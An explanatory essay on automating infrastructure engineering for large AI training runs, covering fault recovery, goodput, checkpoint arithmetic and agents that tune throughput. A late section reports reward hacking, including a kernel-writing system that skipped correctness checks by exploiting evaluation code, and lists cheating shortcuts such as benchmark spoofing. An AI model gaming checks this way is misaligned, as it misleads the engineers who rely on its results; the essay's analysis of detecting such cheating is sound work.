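# Will the engineering of large AI training runs be automated early or late?

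## What is large-run infrastructure engineering, and what would it mean to automate it?

Large-run infrastructure engineering is the work of keeping one AI training job fast and uninterrupted while it runs on thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips (GPUs, or Google's TPUs) built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Every leading language model is trained this way. A lab's flagship run is its largest and most expensive training job, and usually the one that is expected to produce its next leading model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Clusters have grown considerably since then.

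Agents, meaning language models that read logs, run commands and edit code over many steps, already do some of the other work in AI research. Whether they take over large-run infrastructure engineering sooner or later than the rest of that work depends heavily on what the engineers do day to day.

### How one model trains on thousands of chips

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. A backward pass then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, and a program called the optimizer makes the changes. Meta's schedule for its 405-billion-parameter model allowed for 1.2 million steps.

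No single chip can hold a model of that size. At two bytes apiece, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an H100, and the optimizer's own records need several times more again. Engineers therefore split the job, mainly in three ways:

- Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a different share of the batch and combines their gradients at the end of the step.
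- Tensor parallelism cuts individual weight matrices into pieces, so that several chips compute parts of one multiplication. They have to exchange partial results all the time, which is why engineers usually keep this split inside one server or rack.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips, and the batch moves through them in small portions, rather like cars along an assembly line.

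Meta combined all three, and for very long documents it added a fourth split, along the length of the text. Its 16,384 GPUs formed 128 data-parallel groups of 128 GPUs each.

The steps are synchronous, so no group can start the next one until every group has contributed its gradients to the current one. If 16,383 GPUs finish in six seconds and the last one takes seven, the step takes seven. Engineers call the slow machine a straggler, and Meta's team found that a single one could slow down thousands of other GPUs while appearing to work normally. A machine that stops is worse, because the others wait for data that never arrives, and the whole job usually has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. A machine can also keep pace but compute wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point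 out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that one corrupted gradient goes into the update that every worker applies, so the damage spreads at once and its origin becomes hard to trace.

### The five jobs

Looking after such a run consists of five jobs: raising throughput, handling known faults, diagnosing unknown faults, bringing up new hardware, and deciding what to do with a live run.

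*Raising throughput* means getting more tokens per second out of the same chips. Engineers choose how to combine the splits, write faster kernels (the small programs that run on the accelerator) and schedule communication to run during computation. Gains can come from unexpected places. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that one routine normalization kernel occupied so much of each GPU that the communication kernels could not run at the same time. Replacing it with a version from another vendor library cut the time per step by 10%.

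*Handling known faults* covers every failure whose symptoms and fix engineers already know, such as a GPU that reports an uncorrectable memory error. The routine is much the same everywhere. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of operating a 504-GPU training cluster, describes it as detecting the fault, isolating the node or GPU so the scheduler assigns no work to it, allocating a replacement and restarting the session.

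*Diagnosing unknown faults* means finding the cause of a symptom when it isn't obvious. The job may hang or slow down, or the loss (the measure of prediction error) may turn into "not a number". At Reflection, a bug in the communication library kept network card failures from surfacing as errors, so the job stalled until a watchdog timer killed it. Once someone had found the bug, the team could work around it, and faults of that kind moved into the previous category. Much of the engineers' effort goes into moving faults into that category, and Reflection's on-call staff kept a shared logbook so that later shifts could look up earlier failures and their fixes.

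*Bringing up new hardware* happens before a run as much as during it. A new generation of chips needs new kernels, and someone has to check that they compute correctly. Reflection's team compared each kernel with a slower reference version, and when it moved between clusters, it tested whether the step-by-step differences in loss averaged out to zero. While moving to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the team found that an attention kernel gave incorrect results at one setting of the model's internal dimensions. After its experiments showed no loss of quality, it changed the model's design to a more widely supported setting.

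*Deciding what to do with a live run* is the job whose tasks are least fixed. When the loss jumps, someone must choose between waiting, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping a stretch of data. Someone must also judge whether a faster version of the code is worth interrupting the run and risking a new bug. Wan and colleagues write that ByteDance engineers restarting with new code sometimes roll the run back a few steps to check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit.

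### Two measures, and why they multiply

Engineers usually measure speed by model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the accelerators' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the computation the model requires. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (accelerators × peak FLOP/s)

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives it this way and adds a further term for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The short formula omits that term, which grows with the length of the text. Attention accounted for only about 2% of the arithmetic in Reflection's pretraining run, but the omission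 would matter more with very long texts.

Meta's model and cluster serve as a worked example. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the H100's peak as 989.4 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, rounded here to 989.

- Arithmetic per token: 6 × 405 billion = 2.43 trillion FLOP.
- Peak of the cluster: 16,384 × 989 trillion = 16.2 million trillion FLOP/s.
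- At 40% MFU, the cluster delivers 6.48 million trillion FLOP/s.
- Dividing by the arithmetic per token gives about 2.7 million tokens per second.

Meta's own figures ranged from 38% to 43%, so 40% is realistic for that hardware. Each percentage point adds about 67,000 tokens per second, as much as about 400 more GPUs would.

MFU has a blind spot, however. NVIDIA, in a post on reliable training on its DGX Cloud service, objects that it does not fully account for the time a model builder loses to crashes, checkpointing and restarts. Goodput fills that gap. It is the share of elapsed time spent on training progress that is kept:

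goodput = time spent on steps that remain in the final run / total elapsed time

ByteDance calls its version of goodput the effective training time ratio. NVIDIA breaks lost time down as the time spent saving checkpoints, plus the number of errors multiplied by the time to detect and recover from each one. Recovery includes redoing the work since the last checkpoint. If a run stops every three hours, goodput is about 94% when each stop loses ten minutes and 67% when each loses an hour. Engineers can close that gap by detecting errors and recovering from them faster, without making the hardware more reliable.

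A cluster produces useful tokens only while it is making progress that lasts, and then only at the speed MFU allows. Useful output therefore depends on the product:

kept tokens = elapsed seconds × goodput × MFU × accelerators × peak FLOP/s / (6 × parameters)

At 90% goodput, the cluster in the worked case would process about 207 billion kept tokens a day, compared with 230 billion if there were no interruptions. Late in its run, Reflection raised goodput from 73% to 92% with a set of fixes. An improvement of that size increases the number of kept tokens per day about as much as making every training step 25% faster.

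MFU and goodput can be multiplied together only if they treat slow periods consistently. After each restart, Reflection's run took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and the company's goodput figure counts those slow minutes as productive. Its goodput of 77% should therefore be multiplied by the average MFU over all executed steps, which was 18%, rather than by the steady MFU of 21%. The result is about 14% of peak. The formula gives a rough check on this figure. Reflection's mixture-of-experts model uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token, so 6,144 GPUs running at 14% of peak for 21.9 days should process around 26 trillion tokens. Reflection reports 23.8 trillion, which is fairly close.

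Neither number measures model quality. A run can score well on both while silent data corruption damages the parameters, which is one reason the fifth job exists.

### What "early", "late" and "automated" mean

"Early" and "late" mean before or after the rest of AI research and development is automated, including writing research code, running small experiments, and choosing which directions to pursue. Agents taking over large-run engineering in 2029 would be late if they had taken over everything else by 2028, while a takeover in 2035 would be early if the rest followed in 2040. The five jobs may also be automated at different times, so an answer that holds for raising throughput may fail for deciding what to do with a live run.

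Automation also comes in degrees. Take a rack of machines that keeps dropping out of a run.

*Fixed scripts* check for conditions that engineers specified in advance and carry out the response those engineers chose, for example by removing the node, bringing in a spare and restarting. They use no language model and handle only the problems their writers foresaw.

*An agent whose actions a person approves* reads the logs, suggests what is wrong with the rack and proposes a fix, which an engineer accepts or rejects. This can remove most of the labour, but an engineer must still be on call. If the rack fails at four in the morning, the cluster sits idle until that engineer has read the proposal.

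*An agent that acts alone* removes the rack and restarts the run itself, and people look at the record afterwards.

The research literature shows the same gap between proposing and acting. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys the use of language models across this field and finds that work concentrates on building things such as kernels. It also reports that researchers have begun to test whether models can diagnose real production incidents in AI clusters, but not whether they can carry out the repairs.

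### The early view

On the early view, hardly any work in AI research suits an agent better. A program can read tokens per second and hours of uptime off the cluster, so an agent can change the code, check that the results still match, time it and try again hundreds of times without a person judging each attempt. Choosing a research direction offers no such score, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Logs, traces and health checks are already machine-readable, the scheduler already takes commands from software, and an agent can work around the clock. Labs have a strong incentive to start here because a point of MFU is worth so much, and they own the cluster, the incident records and the model. The closest thing to this argument in print is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe most progress in AI as scaling something up,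 seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. They write that the company's model Claude now excels at exactly this kind of work, while people keep their advantage in choosing goals. In one of their examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. With access to the cluster and very little instruction, Claude found the responsible debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where they would have expected two to three days.

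### The late view

On the late view, scripts already handle the faults that are easy to automate, and the ones left to engineers are rare and varied. The same symptom can come from a chip, a switch or last night's change to the code. An agent would have to learn these failures from records that labs mostly keep to themselves. *AOI* (2026), a paper on agents for cloud operations in general, lists restricted access to proprietary operational data and unsafe actions in permission-controlled systems as obstacles to deploying them. Practice is also hard to get, because some faults appear only at full scale, where an hour of trial and error on the worked case's cluster uses 16,384 GPU-hours. Much of what experienced engineers know is tacit, meaning that they have never written it down or could not, and each new generation of chips makes some of it obsolete. Large runs also have a large blast radius,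 which is how much damage one wrong action can do. Botching a small experiment wastes a few GPUs for an afternoon, but restarting a flagship run from a damaged checkpoint, or letting a corrupted run carry on, can set a lab's most expensive project back by weeks. A lab that thinks this way would hand over its coding and small experiments, and perhaps even the choice of which experiments to run, well before it let an agent act alone on the flagship run.

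## How much fault handling is already automated without AI agents?

Fixed scripts already handle the great majority of interruptions, by count, in the largest documented training runs. A script resolves a routine interruption in minutes, but the few that scripts can't resolve can take an engineer hours or days.

### The recovery loop

When a machine fails, the software that supervises a large run takes roughly six steps. The details below come from ByteRobust, which Wan and colleagues describe and ByteDance has used on its own clusters for more than a year.

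1. *Detect.* Monitoring programs check the network cards every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 and the operating system every 2. Without these checks, a failed network card might only come to light when the communication software times out after about ten minutes. The monitor also watches the run itself, for instance for a loss that jumps to five times its previous value.
2. *Locate.* Some alerts name the faulty machine. If none does, the supervisor stops the job and tests the GPUs, then the links inside each machine, then the links between neighbouring machines.
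3. *Remove the machine.* The supervisor evicts it and blocks its network address, so that the scheduler cannot hand it back.
4. *Bring in a spare.* Warm standbys have already loaded the software and passed their own health checks. ByteDance estimates from past failure rates how many machines are likely to fail together and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases, which comes to four for a job on 1,024 machines.
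5. *Restore the checkpoint.* ByteRobust keeps copies of the training state in the memory of other machines, which it picks so that one eviction is unlikely to remove both the original and the backup.
6. *Resume.* The processes reconnect and redo whatever steps the run lost.

Even the order in which the supervisor tries its remedies follows a fixed script.

### Meta's 466 interruptions

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains the best-known count of such failures, though it is now dated. During 54 days of pretraining on the 16,384-GPU cluster, Meta's largest job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of those stops to upgrade firmware or change the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected.

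| Cause | Unexpected stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

These shares are calculated from the counts and differ slightly from Meta's. The share of unexpected stops due to faulty GPUs is 30.1% in Meta's published table, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. Correcting this raises the total GPU share from 58.7% to 64%.

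An unexpected stop came every 3.1 hours on average over the 54 days (1,296 hours). Wan and colleagues quote Meta as reporting a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure is correct only if all 466 stops are counted, including planned ones. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, so hardware alone caused a stop about every four hours.

Meta reports that only three of the 466 interruptions, well under 1%, needed significant manual intervention, and that automation handled the rest. Effective training time stayed above 90%. But Meta doesn't define "significant" or say how many hours engineers spent, and they clearly still did some smaller work. To find slow machines, for example, Meta's tools ranked the most suspicious communications, and engineers investigated the top few.

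Other teams have automated much less. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, describes a run in which someone had to queue a new job by hand after every error. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, scripts retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes, but only 4 of 12 chains of retries successfully resumed training. Even so, median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries, compared with 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Retrying helps mainly with faults that go away without human repair.

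### Isolating machines before knowing the cause

ByteRobust does more than retry. Over three months, it recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. Wan and colleagues sort these incidents into three classes. Explicit failures, about 72% of incidents, produce a clear error message or exit code, and half of these failures are errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for running programs on GPUs. Implicit failures make up 11%. Most of these jobs hang, while others slow down or have a loss that becomes "not a number". The other 17% are manual restarts, in which engineers stop a job to change its code or data.

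The time lost varies widely between classes of fault. An explicit failure takes about a minute to detect, and finding the faulty machine takes another 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took ByteDance's engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and in a case of silent data corruption they needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

ByteRobust mostly avoids doing that search while the cluster waits. When a job hangs, it collects a stack trace, the list of functions a process is currently inside, from every process. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same few points because they are waiting for other machines. The software groups identical traces, treats the biggest groups as healthy, and looks for a parallel group, such as one pipeline, that the remaining machines share. Then it evicts every machine in that parallel group and restarts the job.

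This deliberately evicts healthy machines along with faulty ones. In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline might span eight machines of eight GPUs each, with only one or two of the machines faulty. But each minute the job is stopped wastes 160 GPU-hours, as much as leaving six healthy machines idle for more than three hours. In one hang during an evaluation step, ByteRobust evicted six machines and training continued with spares. Several days of background testing later showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

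If eviction is not the right fix, the supervisor tries a plain restart, then a rollback to an earlier version of the code. As a last resort, it uses replay to locate faults such as silent data corruption. It arranges the machines in a grid and runs a shortened copy of the job separately on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is the one where the failing row and the failing column cross. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance finds is usually the case.

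In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, eviction after a real-time alert resolved about 33% of failures, a plain restart 23%, a code rollback 9% and the replay 1%, for a total of 66%. The stack-trace method presumably resolved some of the remaining third, but these figures don't show how often a person had to step in.

By its own measurement, ByteDance achieved a goodput of up to 97% on 9,600 GPUs, in a three-month job and in a one-month job. Both jobs stayed near their peak until late in training, when goodput fell slightly because a new feature for long texts had caused several code failures and the ageing cluster broke down more often. Recovery from a numerical error (a "not a number" value) took 71 minutes on average and up to two hours, whereas the average for every other listed symptom was under two minutes.

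### Automatic tracing

A stack trace can show that a process is stuck in a data transfer, but not how far the transfer got. At ByteDance, a defective GPU once froze every process almost simultaneously without any error message, and engineers reproduced the fault only after training a small model on several machines for more than six hours. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracing system that ByteDance has since put into production. It runs inside the communication library and records, typically ten times a second, how many pieces of data each GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent, and how many have arrived. If a GPU has prepared more than the card has sent, the fault is probably in the network. If the counts match but no new data appears, the GPU is suspected instead.

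In November and December 2024, the system detected 13,221 interruptions and ran 1,253 automatic analyses of where the trouble started, each taking no more than a minute. In 705 cases, it narrowed the possible origins to a single network flow. Deng and colleagues could not measure how accurate the analyses were, because nobody can label the true cause of every anomaly in production. They also use "root cause" loosely to mean the GPU or network flow where a problem began. Finding the broken part or software bug behind it often still takes other tools or manual work.

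Meta has measured the accuracy of a comparable tool, although under easier conditions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes software that works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to its end. Like ByteDance's tracer, it finds only where the fault is. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs.

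### What a checkpoint costs

Once the software has found and replaced a machine, the remaining loss is mostly arithmetic. Saving a checkpoint stalls training for a moment, so saving constantly is wasteful. Saving rarely is wasteful too, because a failure destroys everything since the last save, which on average is half an interval. As long as failures are much rarer than saves, the share of time lost is about

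loss = save cost / interval + interval / (2 × mean time between failures)

Lengthening the interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2 × save cost × mean time between failures)

and a minimum loss of √(2 × save cost / mean time between failures).

Meta's run averaged 3.1 hours, or 11,160 seconds, between unexpected stops. If each save stalls the run for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is the square root of 2 × 30 × 11,160, which is 818 seconds, or about 14 minutes. The run then loses about 7% of its time. With a 1-second stall, the best interval falls to about 2.5 minutes and the loss to 1.3%.

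Engineers have since cut the stall from 7 to 13 seconds per save with the standard blocking method to 0.01 to 0.04 seconds with ByteRobust, according to ByteDance's tests. ByteRobust is faster because it copies the state to ordinary memory while the GPUs keep computing. With a stall of 0.02 seconds and Meta's failure rate, the formula gives an optimal interval of 21 seconds between saves and a predicted loss of 0.2%. A single step of a large run may take about that long, so ByteRobust's practice of saving after every step is close to optimal.

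The formula leaves out restart time, which accounts for most of the lost time once saves are fast. Wan and colleagues often saw restarts take more than ten minutes in jobs of around 10,000 GPUs. Losing ten minutes every 3.1 hours is a 5.4% loss, far more than the time lost to any sensible checkpoint schedule. Warm standbys shorten restarts, and so does restarting from memory instead of remote storage. Google restarted from memory for its first Gemini models, and *Gemini* (2023) reports that goodput on the largest job rose from 85% to 97%.

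Frequent saves do little against silent data corruption, however. If nobody notices the error for hours, all the checkpoints saved in that time contain it, and the run has to restart from an earlier one.

### Training through a failure

On larger clusters, restarting the whole job after every failure takes too much time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Even after much optimisation, their restarts at that size took up to ten minutes, which would leave as little as 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training.

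Elastic training avoids a full restart by keeping the healthy machines running. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Google system that drops the affected slice of chips after a local failure and continues at about 97% of normal throughput while that slice recovers. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the run had to wait for replacement machines. Hardware fails several times an hour, and even at two failures an hour, ten-minute waits would take up a third of the run.

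Google reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to routine elastic reconfigurations and the other half to rare cases in which elasticity failed. Around 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model. A strict definition of goodput excludes those steps, which leaves about 89%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) uses the 93% figure, debugging steps included, and compares it with 97% for Gemini 1.0, which trained at a smaller scale. Elastic training seems to have limited the time lost to faults as clusters grew, but not eliminated it.

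Meta's version lets each data-parallel group, which holds a complete copy of the model, fail and recover on its own. In the one full-scale test, on about 98,000 GPUs, there were 12 copies of 8,192 GPUs each. When Salpekar and colleagues killed one, the others stalled for about three minutes in total and otherwise kept training while it recovered. Out of every 18 minutes, the run would then have 8 at full strength, 3 of standstill and 7 with 11 of its 12 copies:

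(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The published formula has 11/18, apparently a misprint for 11/12, which gives the stated 80%. The result is a projection from a single short test. It is also unclear whether the missing data harms the model at that scale, though experiments on 256 GPUs found no lasting difference in quality.

Few labs appear to train this way yet. According to *LiveR* (2026), most production systems still stop and restart to change the number of machines. *ElasWave* (2025) presents a research prototype that adapts within a single training step, but it is still at an early experimental stage. In *SPARe* (2026), Lee, Chen and colleagues have machines process overlapping shares of the data so that others can make up for a failed one. They tested this only in simulation, for up to 600,000 GPUs, and it requires two to three times the computation.

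### What is left for people

Meta's more recent experience gives the clearest picture of the faults that still need engineers. In a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which reached 95% to 97% effective training time, automation handled most hardware faults well, except for numerical errors and silent data corruption. These accounted for 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values, and engineers had to use the parameters' position in the model to find the machine that held them.

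People also still write the scripts, repair the hardware that the scripts evict, find the bugs behind code rollbacks, and decide when to change a running job.

This arguably favours "late", because agents would be left with the faults that scripts can't handle. These faults may also be a growing share of the total. Faulty GPU computation has dropped from first to fourth among causes of interruptions at Meta, partly because the company now isolates faulty GPUs aggressively. Silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run, while 5.5% of those in the newer job were attributed to corruption and other numerical errors. The categories don't match exactly, so the comparison only suggests a trend. Meanwhile, engineers get less practice with routine faults.

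The other reading favours "early", because the scripts give an agent both data and ready-made actions (evict, restart, roll back and replay). Mistakes in many of these actions do little harm. If ByteDance accepts losing six or seven healthy machines to remove one or two bad ones, an agent that sometimes evicts the wrong pipeline does no more harm than the existing script. Xu (2026), in *Reliability Engineering Challenges in Networking for AI*, describes current troubleshooting as manual and tedious and plans agents that would use tools like Mycroft, which he helped to develop.

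Google's handling of silent data corruption complicates both readings. On earlier runs, finding a corrupting machine could take many hours. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared intermediate results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, 6% of those repeats exposed real hardware corruption, and it usually identified the faulty chip within minutes. A script now did work that had seemed to need an expert. An agent could help automate more of the remaining hard cases by writing the next detector. That is ordinary software work, and an engineer can review the code before it is used on the flagship run.

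Labs would gain more from better fault handling at larger scale. At 97% goodput, perfect handling would add only about 3% more training, whereas engineers on the same two ByteDance jobs improved MFU by 25% and 58% over the first version of the code. At the 80% goodput Meta projects for 100,000 GPUs, perfect handling would add up to 25%. But most of the loss is time when training is stopped, and Salpekar and colleagues expect two simple software fixes to cut it roughly in half.

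## Can agents learn to speed up training from a throughput score?

The view that automation will come early relies on the fact that a program can measure whether a change made training faster. That measurement can serve as a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program computes without a person judging the attempt. Agents now score very well on small speedup tasks, and they have sped up training jobs on as many as 128 GPUs. Meta's Llama 3 cluster was 128 times larger. Two difficulties make it harder to work at that scale. A program can't easily detect whether a change sped up a run by making the model learn less well, and measuring a change on the full cluster costs about two thousand times as much as on a single server.

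### From a proposed change to a reward

*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, gives an unusually complete procedure for an agent that tries to make a working training recipe faster. A recipe is the set of choices that determines a job's speed, such as how to split the model over the GPUs, what to recompute instead of keeping in memory, and which kernels to run. Each attempt goes through five steps.

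1. *Baseline.* The system runs the existing recipe at least five times on different sets of machines, to learn its normal speed and how much that speed varies.
2. *Proposed change.* The agent looks for the bottleneck in the last run, writes down what it expects to gain, and changes one setting or one group of settings that depend on each other.
3. *Correctness gate.* A program outside the agent's control compares the new configuration with the old one and refuses changes that are known to alter what the model learns. After the run, it also checks that the loss at the first training step is within 5% of the baseline's.
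4. *Timed run.* The job runs for 14 training steps. The system discards the first four, which include start-up effects, and times the other ten.
5. *Reward.* The score is the number of tokens processed per second per GPU, and the reward is the relative gain.

score = tokens in the timed steps / (GPUs × seconds those steps took)

relative gain = new score / baseline score − 1

On GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the agent raised the average score from 724 to 969, a gain of 34%. An attempt that fails the gate gets no credit, however fast it ran.

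### Learning from the score and searching with it

A lab can use such a score in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Speed works well as a reward because it comes in degrees, so a 20% gain earns a higher reward than a 2% gain. With a pass-or-fail test, the model has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Tasks are also plentiful, since every combination of model, chip and cluster is a new task, and engineers can make more by starting from deliberately slow code.

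In search, the agent proposes changes, the program times them, and the best version is kept, all without changing the model's parameters. Search needs only a reliable ranking and perhaps a few dozen measurements, while reinforcement learning may need many thousands. Amazon's system uses search, and in its tests on larger clusters the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model.

Search doesn't strictly need a language model either. Fan and colleagues compared their agent with random search, Bayesian optimisation (a statistical method that uses past scores to choose the next trial), and OptiCo (an earlier system of language-model agents that can change only 11 settings). Each method had the same budget and gate, and made three attempts per model.

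| Method | Gain on MiniMax-M2 (64 GPUs) | GPU-hours used | Gain on GLM-4.5 (128 GPUs) | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 203 | 34% | 669 |
| Bayesian optimisation with a memory filter | 56% | 489 | 4% | 1,695 |
| Random search | 33% | 487 | 8% | 1,688 |
| OptiCo | 22% | 386 | 0% | 1,407 |

Between half and two-thirds of random search's launches failed, many because the configuration did not fit in memory. The agent could read the framework's source code and work out why a configuration had failed. On GLM-4.5, for instance, one promising layout ran out of memory at two different pipeline depths. The agent traced the problem to stored intermediate results and set the job to recompute them instead. It expected this to slow training only slightly because the GPUs were often idle. With this change, the layout was the fastest of all the attempts, 55% faster than the baseline.

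An agent seems able to achieve most of its gain from the score alone. In a separate test on two smaller models, Fan and colleagues hid the logs and profiles, so the agent saw only each run's score and whether it had succeeded. Its average gain fell from 88% to 73% on one model and from 49% to 47% on the other. With five attempts per version, either difference could be chance. If the result holds up, a general-purpose model already knows enough about training systems to make good guesses, and timing the runs is mostly enough to tell which guesses work.

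### Scores on small tasks

The best-known evidence comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

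Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training. Meta's large run already used around 40% of its chips' peak rate, so even perfect code could not have made it more than about 2.5 times faster at the same precision. It is more informative to compare models with each other on the same task, or with the human. Both comparisons show that models are improving very fast at rewriting code, timing it and trying again.

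OpenAI includes two related tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model from 2026. In *KernelGen 1P*, the agent gets a development environment, reference materials and a benchmark. It has to write a correct kernel for OpenAI's own hardware, then reduce the kernel's running time below a baseline. OpenAI reports that Astra performs strongly. This is stronger evidence than the same skill on NVIDIA's chips would be, because the model has presumably seen far less public code for OpenAI's hardware.

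In *NanoGPT*, the agent has one H100 and must train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible. OpenAI computes the reward as

reward = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

and limits it to between 0 and 1. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it needs 27.62% of the baseline time and is about 3.6 times as fast. This scale flattens large gains: a speedup of 10 times would score 90%, and one of 50 times would score 98%. Astra outperforms OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the task. But OpenAI cautions that the test is confined to a small setup and does not demonstrate an ability to design, derisk and operate pretraining runs at frontier scale.

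Later models have improved at general AI research without closing that gap. OpenAI had judged Astra's score on debugging research experiments to be too low to indicate "High" capability in AI self-improvement. In November 2026, it released a successor that was its first public model to meet the High threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes that judgement from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). But the threshold concerns AI research in general, so a model could meet it without being able to run a large cluster.

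Inside the labs, the overall speedup is much smaller than the scores on fixed tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development that Anthropic can attribute to AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, later estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, and possibly as much as 3 times.

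### When the score rises and training does not improve

An agent that maximises a measured speed will also find ways to raise the measurement without raising the actual speed, which researchers call reward hacking. The standard example is the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system for writing GPU kernels that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary versions of common operations. Within days, outside programmers checked the kernels and found that one with a claimed speedup of 150 times was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check by reusing memory.

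Test designers now expect this. OpenAI's description of KernelGen 1P lists three invalid shortcuts: spoofing the benchmark, doing the calculation on the host computer's ordinary processor, and overfitting to the grading program. In another OpenAI test, agents train a model for a target benchmark, and a language model reviews each attempt and gives cheats a reward of zero. Varied tests also make it harder for a kernel to succeed by fitting one test case. The benchmark in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) covers several kinds of kernel, two number formats and a range of problem sizes.

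Faked timings are a problem for reinforcement learning, because a model that is rewarded for cheating learns to cheat. They are less of a threat to a flagship training run, because an engineer who installs a fake speedup will see soon after launch that the cluster processes tokens no faster than before.

A change that really does speed up training but makes the model learn worse is much harder to notice. Fan and colleagues give two examples from the settings of a common training framework. The first is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. It caps how many tokens each part accepts and drops the rest. The second looks like a communication setting, but it also makes the software add up gradients in 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. With either setting, the job runs faster and otherwise appears normal.

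Amazon's gate blocks both settings because engineers have listed them. Fan and colleagues tested it on runs with known faults to see what else it would catch.

- It refused all 29 faulty configurations. It also passed all 460 legitimate runs.
- It rejected all 5 runs with code faults that changed the model's predictions, such as labels shifted by one token. These raised the first loss by more than 150%.
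- It missed all 9 runs with other code faults, most of which affected only the update. In one of them, the software failed to combine some of the gradients across GPUs.

The check misses broken updates because it uses the loss at the first step, which the software computes before updating any parameters. Even multiplying the learning rate by ten moved that loss by only 0.02%, and the gate refused the change only because the learning rate is on its list.

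Checking the loss later doesn't work well in short tests, because two runs of exactly the same recipe can drift apart from the third step on, by as much as 16.5% on one model. When Fan and colleagues applied a standard convergence test to 702 pairs of identical runs, 151 pairs failed. A rule strict enough to catch faults would therefore also reject good speedups. A much longer comparison works better. Over 1,000 steps, one of the agent's recipes stayed as close to the original recipe as to a second run of itself. But 1,000 steps is less than 0.1% of the 1.2 million that Meta planned for its largest Llama 3 model, so an error that builds up slowly could still pass.

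Engineers can require the new loss curve to match the old one bit for bit, as ByteDance does after some restarts. This works for changes that should leave the arithmetic untouched. But many faster kernels add the same numbers in a different order, so rounding makes the results slightly different even when the kernel is correct.

Fan and colleagues consider the nine misses less serious for their own system because it changes only settings, not code. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that rewrites the training code, as Claude does in Anthropic's speed-up task. Many of the remaining gains on a well-tuned run are likely to come from rewriting code.

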